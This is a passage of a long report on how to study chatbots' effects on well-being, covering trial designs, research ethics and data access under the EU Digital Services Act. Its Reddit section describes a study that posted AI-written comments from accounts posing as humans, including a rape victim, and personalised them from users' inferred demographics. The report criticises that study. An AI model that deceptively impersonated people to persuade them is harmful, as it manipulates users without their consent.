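Researchers can also encourage a randomly chosen group to use a chatbot, for example by giving them a subscription or a training course, while leaving everyone free to use it or not. They then divide the difference in average outcomes between the groups by the difference in chatbot use (the first stage), as in a deactivation trial.

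People who are given access to an AI tool may not use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba that gave customer service agents an AI tool for answering customers. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat.

An encouragement trial needs many more participants when its first stage is weak, meaning that the encouragement changes few people's chatbot use. Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people who regularly use a chatbot from 60% to 75%, and regular use makes a person lonelier by 0.10 SD. The average effect of the offer is then only 0.015 SD (0.15 × 0.10), and detecting it would take almost 70,000 people in each group. If researchers instead recruit only people who have never used a chatbot, and training raises use from 5% to 45%, the average effect is 0.04 SD and the trial needs 9,800 people in each group.

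An encouragement trial is the best way to study people who have not yet started using chatbots, but there are fewer such people every year. Those who remain may be older or more wary of technology than the people who started in 2023, in which case the results would not apply to typical users. A deactivation trial avoids this problem because it needs only existing users.

A weekly training class could also make people less lonely even if they never open the chatbot, because it gets them out of the house and introduces them to others. This would violate the exclusion restriction, so the comparison group should attend a class of the same length on another subject, such as photo editing.

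### One feature at a time

When nearly everybody has a chatbot, researchers can still randomize what it does. Participants don't have to give anything up, so they have little reason to cheat or drop out. In their trial of ChatGPT's voice mode, Fang and colleagues randomized both the mode and the topic of conversation, which let them study the two with one set of participants.

Memory is another feature that companies can switch on or off. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. One kept a summary of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and the third had neither. Participants asked for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and 999 finished. Only about 10% of those who started dropped out, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the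 groups.

People felt closer to the chatbot each day, whichever version they had. Memory had no significant effect on closeness, but the trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and its estimate for memory (0.03 SD) has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.3 to +0.3. A trial of this size could fail to detect a feature's effect even if it were as large as any found in the ChatGPT abstention trial.

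The trial also shows how hard it is to change one feature in isolation. After the first conversation, people with the memory chatbot were 0.35 SD less inclined to follow its advice than people with the plain one, even though it had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise answers may have been the cause. A cleaner comparison would give both chatbots identical instructions and vary only whether the summary of past conversations is included.

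By the end of the study, participants who used the plain chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than at the start. Akbulut and colleagues link this to other evidence that chatbots affect human relationships. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so five days of thinking about relationship problems could have had the same effect. Adding a group that spends the same time writing about those problems without a chatbot would help separate the two explanations.

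A company could run this kind of trial on a much larger scale by releasing memory or a new voice to a random half of its users first. It could then easily reach the 156,800 people per group needed to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. But the trial would still compare two versions of a chatbot, rather than compare using a chatbot with not using one.

### When access arrived everywhere at once

ChatGPT became available across the United States on a single day, so no region can serve as a later-treated comparison. Researchers can instead use an exposure design, which compares people for whom the product was likely to be more or less useful, judged by what they did before it existed. Blank and colleagues used this approach to study home internet use.

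They began with records of which websites households visited in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could do or help with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites where this was true of at least four of the five:

*exposure = sum of (share of 2021 browsing time on each site × 1 if the site scores 4 or 5, otherwise 0)*

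Wikipedia scores 5, the job site Indeed 4, Google 3 and YouTube 1. A household that spent 6% of its time on Wikipedia, 4% on Indeed, 40% on Google and 50% on YouTube would have an exposure of 10%, close to the average of 10.7%.

Exposure predicted who took up ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used it on a home computer, compared with 12% of the least exposed third. After adjusting for income, age, city and the general types of sites they visited, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised adoption by 2.5 percentage points. The F-statistic was 104, far above the usual minimum of 10.

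Blank and colleagues then used exposure as an instrument for adoption and compared browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022. For each unit of exposure (on a logarithmic scale), leisure browsing rose by 0.029 log points and adoption by 0.019:

*0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5 log points*

That would mean adopting ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 18, so the data support an increase, but its size is very uncertain.

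The method assumes that a household's 2021 browsing is related to later changes in leisure only through ChatGPT. But a student who spent 2021 on homework sites might have graduated by 2024 and have more free time, with or without AI. Comparing households of similar age that visited similar types of site should remove some of this bias. Browsing trends did not differ significantly between more and less exposed households in the year before ChatGPT's release, although that comparison would not detect the effect of a graduation in 2023.

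The study also counts anyone who ever opened ChatGPT as an adopter, but exposure predicted how much time households spent on it as well as whether they adopted it. If some of the extra leisure came from heavier use by people who would have tried ChatGPT anyway, dividing by the increase in adoption exaggerates the effect of adopting it.

In a November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues reported that adoption reduced productive browsing, such as job searches and education. In the March 2026 version, which uses a different baseline period and follows households for longer, they report no significant change. The confidence interval includes both a fall of more than half and more than a doubling, so the newer result does not show that productive browsing stayed the same.

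The same approach could in principle be used to study loneliness, if a long-running survey had both browsing records and answers about well-being from before 2022. But the most and least exposed thirds of households differed in adoption by only 8 percentage points. If using ChatGPT made people lonelier by 0.10 SD, average loneliness in the two groups would differ by 0.008 SD. Detecting that difference with a simple comparison would require 245,000 people in each group, and the browsing panel has a little over 200,000 households in total.

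Exposure designs are more promising for outcomes that may change a lot, including where people get their information. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT reduced the share of browsing time households spent on news sites by 3.9 percentage points. An election study could use the same browsing records to see which news sites lost readers and survey those households about what they knew.

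## Ethical limits on withholding and withdrawing chatbots

Most experiments on chatbots take a chatbot away from people or delay their access to it. When researchers pay adults to stop using one, each person agrees to the loss and can change their mind. When researchers delay a campus licence, they make that decision for thousands of students. If a company removes a companion chatbot, researchers who study the effects did not cause the loss, but they still have duties to the people they study.

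### Payment for giving up a chatbot

Participants in the ChatGPT abstention trial gave informed consent, and Stanford University's ethics board approved the protocol. Consent can still be flawed if the payment is an undue inducement, meaning it is so attractive that people accept a risk they would otherwise think unwise or hide a reason they should not take part.

Zhao and colleagues paid participants $80 for two weeks, which compensates them for a real loss but is too little to tempt most adults into something dangerous. A twelve-week trial at $100 a week would pay $1,200, which is more worrying because someone behind on the rent might enroll without mentioning that they talk to ChatGPT during panic attacks. But if the payment were lower, more of the most attached users would decline to take part.

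The conditions attached to the money may matter more than the amount. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, someone who badly needed ChatGPT's help on the thirteenth day could lose the whole $80 by using it. Paying $5.71 for each day of abstinence would reduce that loss to $5.71, and researchers could pay the full amount to anyone who stopped for safety reasons.

Easier exits would make a trial less precise, but not by much. Suppose they cause compliance to fall from 81% to 76%. The trial would then need more people by a factor of:

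*(0.81 ÷ 0.76)² ≈ 1.14*

Researchers would have to recruit 14% more people and keep surveying those who resume using AI.

### People who rely on a chatbot

Zhao and colleagues list no eligibility criteria about distress, disability or a need for AI at work. Participants could judge for themselves whether losing access was a risk, but people may not foresee how much they will miss something they use every day.

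*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from a campaign against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show such losses happen, but not how often. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a software update. An experiment that screens recruits only for depression could miss someone like her.

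A trial could protect such people in several ways, each of which limits what it can find:

| Participant | Possible safeguard | Cost to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to a chatbot when distressed | Exclude people at immediate risk of suicide, and show crisis lines on every blocked page | The results do not cover the people at highest risk |
| Needs a chatbot because of a disability, for example to describe images | Allow that use | Abstinence is incomplete |
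| Depends on a chatbot for work or study | Let the person choose a start date and pause for deadlines | The results come from quieter weeks |
| Is attached to a companion chatbot | Give notice, reduce use gradually and save past conversations | The results do not show the effect of a sudden loss |

Researchers should apply any exclusions before random assignment, so that the groups stay comparable. They also need a trained person to read worrying survey answers on the day they arrive. If a team asks 300 people about their mood every day but opens the data only when the trial ends, it could record a crisis without responding to it.

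### Notice before an ending

The experiment on advance notice that Do and colleagues cite is *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In it, 26 people interacted with an AI companion that then disappeared either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss (p = 0.011), and the clearest difference was in sadness. The warning reduced loss by 1.55 SD among people who had become more attached to the companion and by 0.81 SD among the others.

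These estimates are probably too large. If each group had 13 people, a simple comparison would be statistically significant only if the difference reached:

*1.96 × √(2 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.77 SD*

Comparing people by attachment splits the 26 into even smaller groups. An experiment also cannot reproduce the loss of a companion that someone has talked to for years. In Do and colleagues' forum data, a lack of notice was not clearly associated with worse immediate reactions.

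Even so, warning people takes so little effort that weak evidence justifies it. The case for reducing use gradually is weaker, because Kim and colleagues tested only a warning. In a deactivation trial, researchers should give both groups the same notice and take baseline measurements before giving it, since people may use a chatbot more when they know they are about to lose it.

### Equipoise and delayed access

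People who wait for a chatbot have usually not agreed to wait. The usual justification for making them wait is equipoise, or real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better off. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) applies this principle to trials that randomize whole groups, such as schools or villages. It covers health research, but much of it also fits a campus rollout.

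Experts have good reason to be uncertain about chatbots in education. Exam scores fell among Chinese students who took up AI, mathematics scores rose in Sierra Leonean classrooms that used Gemini, and American adults who gave up AI assistants became slightly less lonely. If one product improves mathematics and makes students lonelier, experts may agree on the evidence but disagree about which effect matters more. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 questions that the guidelines leave unclear, including how equipoise applies to policies.

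Weijer and colleagues say that a trial must not deprive the comparison group of an effective programme that its members would otherwise have had. Promising them access later does not excuse this. If a university can train only ten departments a term, randomizing the order deprives nobody, because most departments would have had to wait anyway. If it already has licences for everyone and holds half of them back, it is delaying access only for the research.

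Researchers disagree about whether a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the product, is more ethical than one with a permanent comparison group. Goldstein and colleagues quote Gopichandran and colleagues, who describe the design as a compromise when an intervention is known to work. The philosopher Ariella Binik replies that it has no ethical advantage, because delaying something likely to do more good than harm is also wrong. Binik's argument is stronger, because even a short delay is justified only under equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about whether people are better off with the product or without it.

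A stepped-wedge trial can also give people a product after it has begun to look harmful. In the hypothetical rollout to three groups of schools, group A was 2 points lonelier than group C by the third term, but group C still got the chatbot in the fourth. An independent board could review the results each term and stop the rollout if loneliness rose by more than an agreed amount. The schools would also need a plan for withdrawing the chatbot from groups A and B.

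A random order gives every school the same chance of going first, but waiting may be worse for some schools than for others. Students at a wealthy school can buy their own subscriptions in the meantime. Researchers could give poorer schools a higher chance of early access and correct for the unequal chances when they analyse the results.

### Consent for a campus or school

A university president can agree to enrol the university but cannot consent on behalf of its students. Weijer and colleagues explain that consent by proxy is for people who cannot decide for themselves, and that the proxy should know their values well. Adult students can decide for themselves, and a president does not know the values of thousands of them well. The president's role is to judge whether the trial suits the institution, including its cost and the demands on staff.

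Researchers therefore need each student's own consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. Weijer and colleagues would allow a waiver only if the study would be infeasible without one and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, add that regulations also require that the waiver not violate participants' rights or welfare.

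*Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes the FIRST trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard or more flexible rules on working hours. The trial shows how broad a waiver of consent can be. The programme directors agreed to take part, but nobody asked the individual trainees, because everyone in a programme had to follow the same schedule.

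Offering a campus licence is easier to justify than blocking chatbots throughout a dormitory, because students don't have to use the licence, while a resident who objects to the block might have to move out. In either case, researchers can ask for separate consent to the loneliness survey and to the collection of chat logs, even if they have a waiver for the random assignment. Lecturers and teachers may also be participants, and they may feel pressure to agree if their employer supports the trial. Weijer and colleagues therefore recommend discussing consent without managers present and not telling managers who refused.

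Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed stepped-wedge trials and found that almost half of those with a statement about patients' consent had not obtained it or had waived it, many without giving a clear reason. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* argues that telling people about a study can be valuable even when researchers do not need their permission. For example, a university could email every student to explain a chatbot's rollout and name someone to contact.

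Goldstein and colleagues describe another dispute, over how ethics committees should review research on government programmes. Watson and colleagues argue that a government would carry out its programme with or without the research, so a committee should review only what the researchers do, such as collecting data. Weijer and Taljaard reply that randomizing who gets the programme changes it, and that committees exist to protect participants, whoever is in charge. By Weijer and Taljaard's reasoning, a committee reviewing a randomized trial within a programme like Estonia's AI Leap would examine who gets which kind of access as well as the surveys.

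### Children, partners and people in chat logs

Researchers who study schoolchildren normally ask a parent for permission and the child for agreement, known as assent. A school principal's approval cannot replace either. A permission letter about giving up companion chatbots may reveal to parents that their child has one. Sending the same letter to every family would avoid this. Children should also be told beforehand that researchers will keep their answers private unless a child seems to be in danger.

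Giving companion chatbots to teenagers who do not use them would be hard to defend while companies are restricting young people's access for safety reasons. Following teenagers who lose access under such a restriction is easier to justify, because the researchers do not create the risk.

Trials of couples need separate consent from each partner. One partner may be using a chatbot to plan how to leave an abusive relationship. Assigning both to give up AI would cut off that help, and asking why one of them refused could put that person in danger. Researchers should let either partner withdraw the couple without giving a reason.

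These experiments can also affect people who never enrolled. A colleague may spend more time answering questions after a participant gives up ChatGPT, and a participant's chat logs may describe his sister's divorce. Under Weijer and colleagues' definition, the sister becomes a research participant if researchers obtain identifiable private information in order to study her. She probably isn't a participant if they are studying only how her brother uses ChatGPT.

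Goldstein and colleagues discuss the term "research bystanders" for people who are affected by a study but don't participate in it. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that bystanders deserve protection too. In a chatbot trial, software on the participant's own computer could label each conversation by topic and send the researchers only the label. The researchers could then learn, for example, that 3% of conversations concerned relationships without reading what a participant wrote about a sister's divorce. Privacy rules may also limit the release of fuller logs.

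### Removals that researchers did not choose

Researchers who study a ban or a company's removal of a chatbot did not decide to withdraw it, so they do not need equipoise to justify the withdrawal. They do need it if they help choose the date or the users affected, because the removal is then partly their experiment.

A more rigorous study of a chatbot's removal may require treating users less considerately. Researchers want a baseline survey from before anyone knew about the change, but users benefit from an early warning. Suppose a company tells a research team in May that it will close a companion chatbot in July. If the team surveys users in May without mentioning the closure, it hides news that matters to them. An existing monthly survey would provide the baseline without this secrecy, so the company could announce the closure immediately.

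Studying old forum posts doesn't take a chatbot away from anyone, but quoting them can expose the people who wrote them. Someone who searches for a distinctive sentence about a companion's "death" may find the account that posted it. Researchers can paraphrase such a post or ask its author for permission to quote it.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what about 689,000 users saw in their news feeds. For some users, it left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words, and for others it left out a share of those containing negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negatively. Those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

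The study caused an outcry when it appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014. According to *Bit by Bit*, critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Facebook's data policy at the time of the experiment did not mention research. Cornell University, whose researchers helped design and write up the study, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

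PNAS's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* defended the decision to publish the study, noting that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research. But it expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, said the company had wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, and that the effects were tiny.

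A tiny average effect does not prove minimal risk, however. If a manipulation caused a serious reaction in one person in 10,000 (an invented rate), 15 people in a group of 150,000 would have that reaction, and the average would barely change. Facebook did not screen for depression and could not easily have noticed such people. It could instead have asked users in advance whether they would join occasional experiments without knowing the details, then told them afterwards what it had done.

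### Undisclosed AI persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted the comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments were written in the voice of someone with personal experience, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts.

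The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. After an outcry, the team decided not to publish it.

The moderators objected that users had come to talk to people and had not agreed to be research subjects, and that the forum's rules required commenters to disclose AI writing. They also complained that the team had started personalising its arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

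The researchers replied that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be before someone uses it maliciously. They said that, to prevent harm, one of them had read every comment before posting it.

Their question was important, but the need for secrecy does not justify what they did. By Weijer and colleagues' standard, researchers can waive consent only if the study poses minimal risk and would be infeasible without the waiver, and telling a false story of rape to someone discussing sexual violence could do real harm. The team could also have asked the moderators for permission without alerting individual users. Velez and colleagues later hid political arguments in an AI assistant, but their participants were voters they had recruited and paid. That trial could not show how strangers on a forum would react, but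 it shows that researchers can study covert persuasion with people who have agreed to take part in a study.

### Untested changes as experiments

Defenders of Facebook argued more broadly that companies change their products all the time without knowing what will happen or asking anyone's consent. A company that gives a new chatbot personality to everyone exposes every user to an unknown risk and has no comparison group. Starting with a random half exposes fewer people and may reveal a harm before the rest encounter it. On this view, it makes little sense to object only to the experiment.

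People often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes this reaction, which Meyer and colleagues call the "A/B illusion". Researchers dispute how general it is. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original result but concluded from six modified versions that it was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) defend the finding against them in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*.

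Research rules can also discourage openness. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center notes that Facebook would have escaped the controversy if it had manipulated users' emotions for purely internal purposes. American research rules cover work designed to produce general knowledge, so Facebook was exposed to criticism because it published.

The argument holds only when the company might reasonably have given either version to everyone. It does not justify the Zurich study, because nobody was planning to introduce AI trauma counsellors to the forum as a routine update. It also fails if researchers choose a version because they expect it to hurt people. In addition, people in a hidden test cannot protest against a change they do not know about. When GPT-4o disappeared for everyone, users noticed and protested, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days.

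Companies also make untested changes without users' consent, which is a reason to ask more of companies rather than less of researchers. A company has a strong case for keeping a random tenth of its users on an old model for three weeks without asking each of them, provided it has no good evidence that either model is safer. It should still tell users that it runs such tests, let them opt out, and end the test early if one group starts to do badly.

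## Access to data and to company rollouts

Outside researchers can't order a company to test a new model on a random share of its users, and they may never learn that such a test took place. They also lack most of the records they would need to study a past rollout.

| What a study needs | Who holds it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| The date each place and account got a product or feature | The company | Launch announcements |
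| Random assignment in the company's own tests | The company | Almost nothing |
| Logs of how much people use the chatbot, and for what | The company, and users for their own accounts | Whatever volunteers share |
| The model version behind each answer | The company | Model names and release notes |
| Loneliness, beliefs or illness | Survey teams and health services | Survey data, and health records with permission |

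Survey teams and health services have records of how people are doing but not of how those people use chatbots. To join these records to a company's logs, researchers need an identifier that appears in both, such as an email address, and a legal basis for using it. They usually have to ask each person for consent.

### Why launch dates are not enough

Companies often release a feature gradually, so an announcement may give only the date when the first accounts got it. Suppose a company announces a memory feature in Ireland on 1 March, half of Irish users have it on an average day that month, and it makes them lonelier by 0.10 SD. (These numbers are invented.) Comparing Ireland with a country that doesn't have the feature yet would show an effect of 0.05 SD, which takes four times as many people to detect. Researchers who knew the share of accounts with the feature could divide the estimate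 by it, as with any first stage. The study of Change.org's writing tool excludes the test period because this information was unavailable.

Asking users which version they have would bring back the selection problem, even if the company had assigned the feature at random. Heavy users are more likely to notice a new feature, so they would be over-represented among the people who report having it.

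Model versions are also hard to track. A company can update a model without renaming it, and some chatbots route each question to one of several models, so two people using the same product at the same time may get answers from different models.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to request some of these records from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*,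 so researchers can't yet use them to study a companion chatbot such as Replika.

It is unclear whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The figure of 159.1 million monthly users comes from OpenAI, and PYMNTS reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published figures count only search use.

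*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that designating ChatGPT a search engine leaves most conversation with it uncovered. The law should cover asking ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not cover discussing whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is still open. They say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The law also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. But their comparison with Snapchat suggests the opposite, because the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service.

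The boundary between searches and private conversations would be awkward to apply in any case. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. Someone might talk about a break-up for an hour and then ask for a therapist nearby, and only the last question would trigger a search. Researchers who received only the search records would miss the hour most relevant to loneliness. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a request for search records has a much firmer basis than a request for private conversations.

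### How vetted access works

Article 40(4) of the DSA lets approved researchers obtain non-public data. Under the conditions reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

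The research must help to identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess companies' efforts to reduce them. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being, to minors and to elections, so studies of loneliness or political belief could qualify. The right would not help a trial of American users, such as the ChatGPT abstention trial.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. For ChatGPT, the regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Dublin. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment, but the Irish regulator decides. If it approves the application, it sends OpenAI a formal request that sets the deadline and the conditions of access.

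The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual histories of what users saw and did, records of changes to content-moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment where the data never leave the host's computers. Each researcher then has an individual login, and the operator records who used the data.

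OpenAI could ask for changes to a request only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It would have to propose an alternative. Under the regulation, commercial considerations should affect how a company provides data but should not be an automatic reason for refusal.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. The company then has 15 days to object, and the regulator has 15 more to respond. If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which must begin within 20 working days and end within another 40. The regulator does not have to take part. If every step takes the full standard time, the total is:

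*16 weeks + about 4 weeks + 13 weeks ≈ 33 weeks*

That is nearly eight months before the company hands over anything, and a chatbot may change models several times in that period.

A simpler route, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can already see. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that researchers apply directly to the company. They must consider this route before seeking vetted status, according to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The route is useful for studying posts on a social network, but less so for studying chatbots, because most chatbot conversations are private.

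### No right to a randomized rollout

Article 40 requires companies to give access to data, but it does not let researchers or regulators decide who gets a chatbot, delay a feature for a random group, or make a company survey its users. If OpenAI has never asked users about loneliness, it can respond to a request for that data by saying it has none.

Researchers might still be able to use randomization that a company has already done. Suppose OpenAI gives a new voice to a random half of its European users for six months. A research team could recruit users for a survey about loneliness and, with their consent, request their test assignments through the Irish regulator. Because the company assigned the voice at random, the team would not need to have surveyed users before the test.

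This plan would fail if the new voice affected who agreed to take part. The team would also have to survey people during the test or soon afterwards, which requires knowing that the test existed. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls a version of this problem the "data standoff": researchers must specify the data they want, which is difficult before they have seen what a company holds. The delegated regulation requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete.

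### A slow start

The process opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Around the same time, the law firm Matheson noted that the Irish regulator had not used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications submitted by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

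Some delay is normal for a new system, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers. There are signs of progress. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. That investigation concerns clicks, which Google records, but a study of loneliness would need both a company's logs and a survey run by someone outside the company.

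### Data from volunteers

Researchers can get data without going through the company by asking users to share their own. Many chatbots let people download their past conversations, which can date from before the study began. Because users consent individually, researchers can also link the conversations to survey answers.

The main bias in donated data comes from who agrees to share it. At the ChatGPT abstention trial's follow-up, 326 of 442 respondents shared records of their use. The rate was 74% in both groups, which is reassuring. But these losses came on top of the trial's dropout, which was higher among controls, so the records covered 56% of the people originally assigned to fourteen days without AI and 48% of the controls, who were assigned to one day.

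People may be especially reluctant to share personal conversations. Suppose 10% of users confide in a chatbot, and 30% of them donate their data, compared with 75% of everyone else (invented numbers). The share of confiders among donors would be:

*(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 4%*

A researcher would underestimate how common it is to confide in chatbots by more than half. More people would probably donate their data if asked for only the times and lengths of their conversations, but the researcher would not learn what they talked about.

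Browser extensions collect data as people use a chatbot and can also block or change what they see, so researchers can use them to run experiments that no company would. But extensions depend on how the company builds its website. The extension that Zhao and colleagues used could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone only because the website listed each account's recent conversations, and a redesign could have disabled this check midway through the trial.

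Browser extensions miss most phone use, so someone who writes reports with ChatGPT on a computer and talks to it about a divorce on a phone could look like a purely practical user. People who know that software is recording them may also avoid sensitive subjects.

Companies can also obstruct this kind of research. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had installed the extension themselves.

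### Analysis inside the company

A company can study all its users without asking for volunteers. To protect privacy, it can have software classify conversations and give researchers only totals. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), a team that included OpenAI economists, classified about 1.1 million conversations this way for *How People Use ChatGPT*. Zhao and colleagues cite their finding that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, compared with 3.2% of conversation topics in the abstention trial. The two measures differ, but nothing in them suggests that the trial's participants were hiding personal conversations.

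Small percentages like these are sensitive to classification errors. Suppose 2% of conversations are truly personal, and the software recognises 90% of those but also mislabels 2% of the rest. It would report:

*0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.8%*

The reported share would be nearly double the true one, even though the software was right about 98% of the time. Outsiders can't correct for this unless the company tells them how often the software makes each kind of mistake.

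Companies can also survey users and link the answers to their logs, as OpenAI and MIT researchers did in 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations with a survey of over 4,000 users. Without random assignment, such data have the same selection problem as any comparison of heavy and light users. They also cover only one company's product, so a person who switches to Claude looks the same as one who stops using AI.

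The larger weakness is that the company chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. Outside researchers could write the analysis code in advance and have the company run it on data they never see, under an agreement to publish every planned result. This would protect users' privacy and make it harder for the company to leave out an unwelcome finding. The researchers would still have to trust that the company ran the code on complete data.

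### Who controls a joint study

In a joint study, the company can supply both the logs and the random assignment. Whether readers should trust the results depends partly on who controls each stage of the study, and this differed among three of the main trials.

| Trial | Design | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Academics and Meta staff together, with academics having the final say | Meta controlled the raw records | Meta could not block results |
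| ChatGPT use, by MIT and OpenAI | MIT and OpenAI staff together | Participants talked to ChatGPT on OpenAI's service | Joint authorship, with no public terms that appear to settle who had the final say |
| Abstention from AI assistants | The university-led team | The team's own surveys and extension, plus records participants shared | The team alone |

The academics in Meta's partnership took no pay from the company, and the teams registered their analysis plans in advance. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But in *Independence by Permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he argued that the partnership should not be a model for later ones, partly because the academics depended on Meta's staff to learn what data existed, much as applicants do under the DSA.

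Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later questioned another experiment from the same project, which replaced Facebook's ranked feed with posts in chronological order. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that spread less of this news than usual. The original team stood by its results but accepted that a different algorithm might have produced different ones.

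The criticism also matters for the deactivation trials, which took place in the same weeks. Their controls returned to Facebook while Meta was temporarily changing it, so leaving the platform might have had a different effect at another time. This does not make the estimates wrong for autumn 2020, but it shows why a partnership agreement should require the company to record every relevant change during a trial and give researchers the record. Chatbot studies need this even more, because a new model can change every conversation at once.

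OpenAI had a more direct role in its trial with MIT, since some of its employees were among the authors. They knew the product and could help vary it, but they also had a say in interpreting findings about their employer. The paper did report an unfavourable finding, that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end of the month. Readers can't tell from this whether the company would have accepted a randomized result showing harm.

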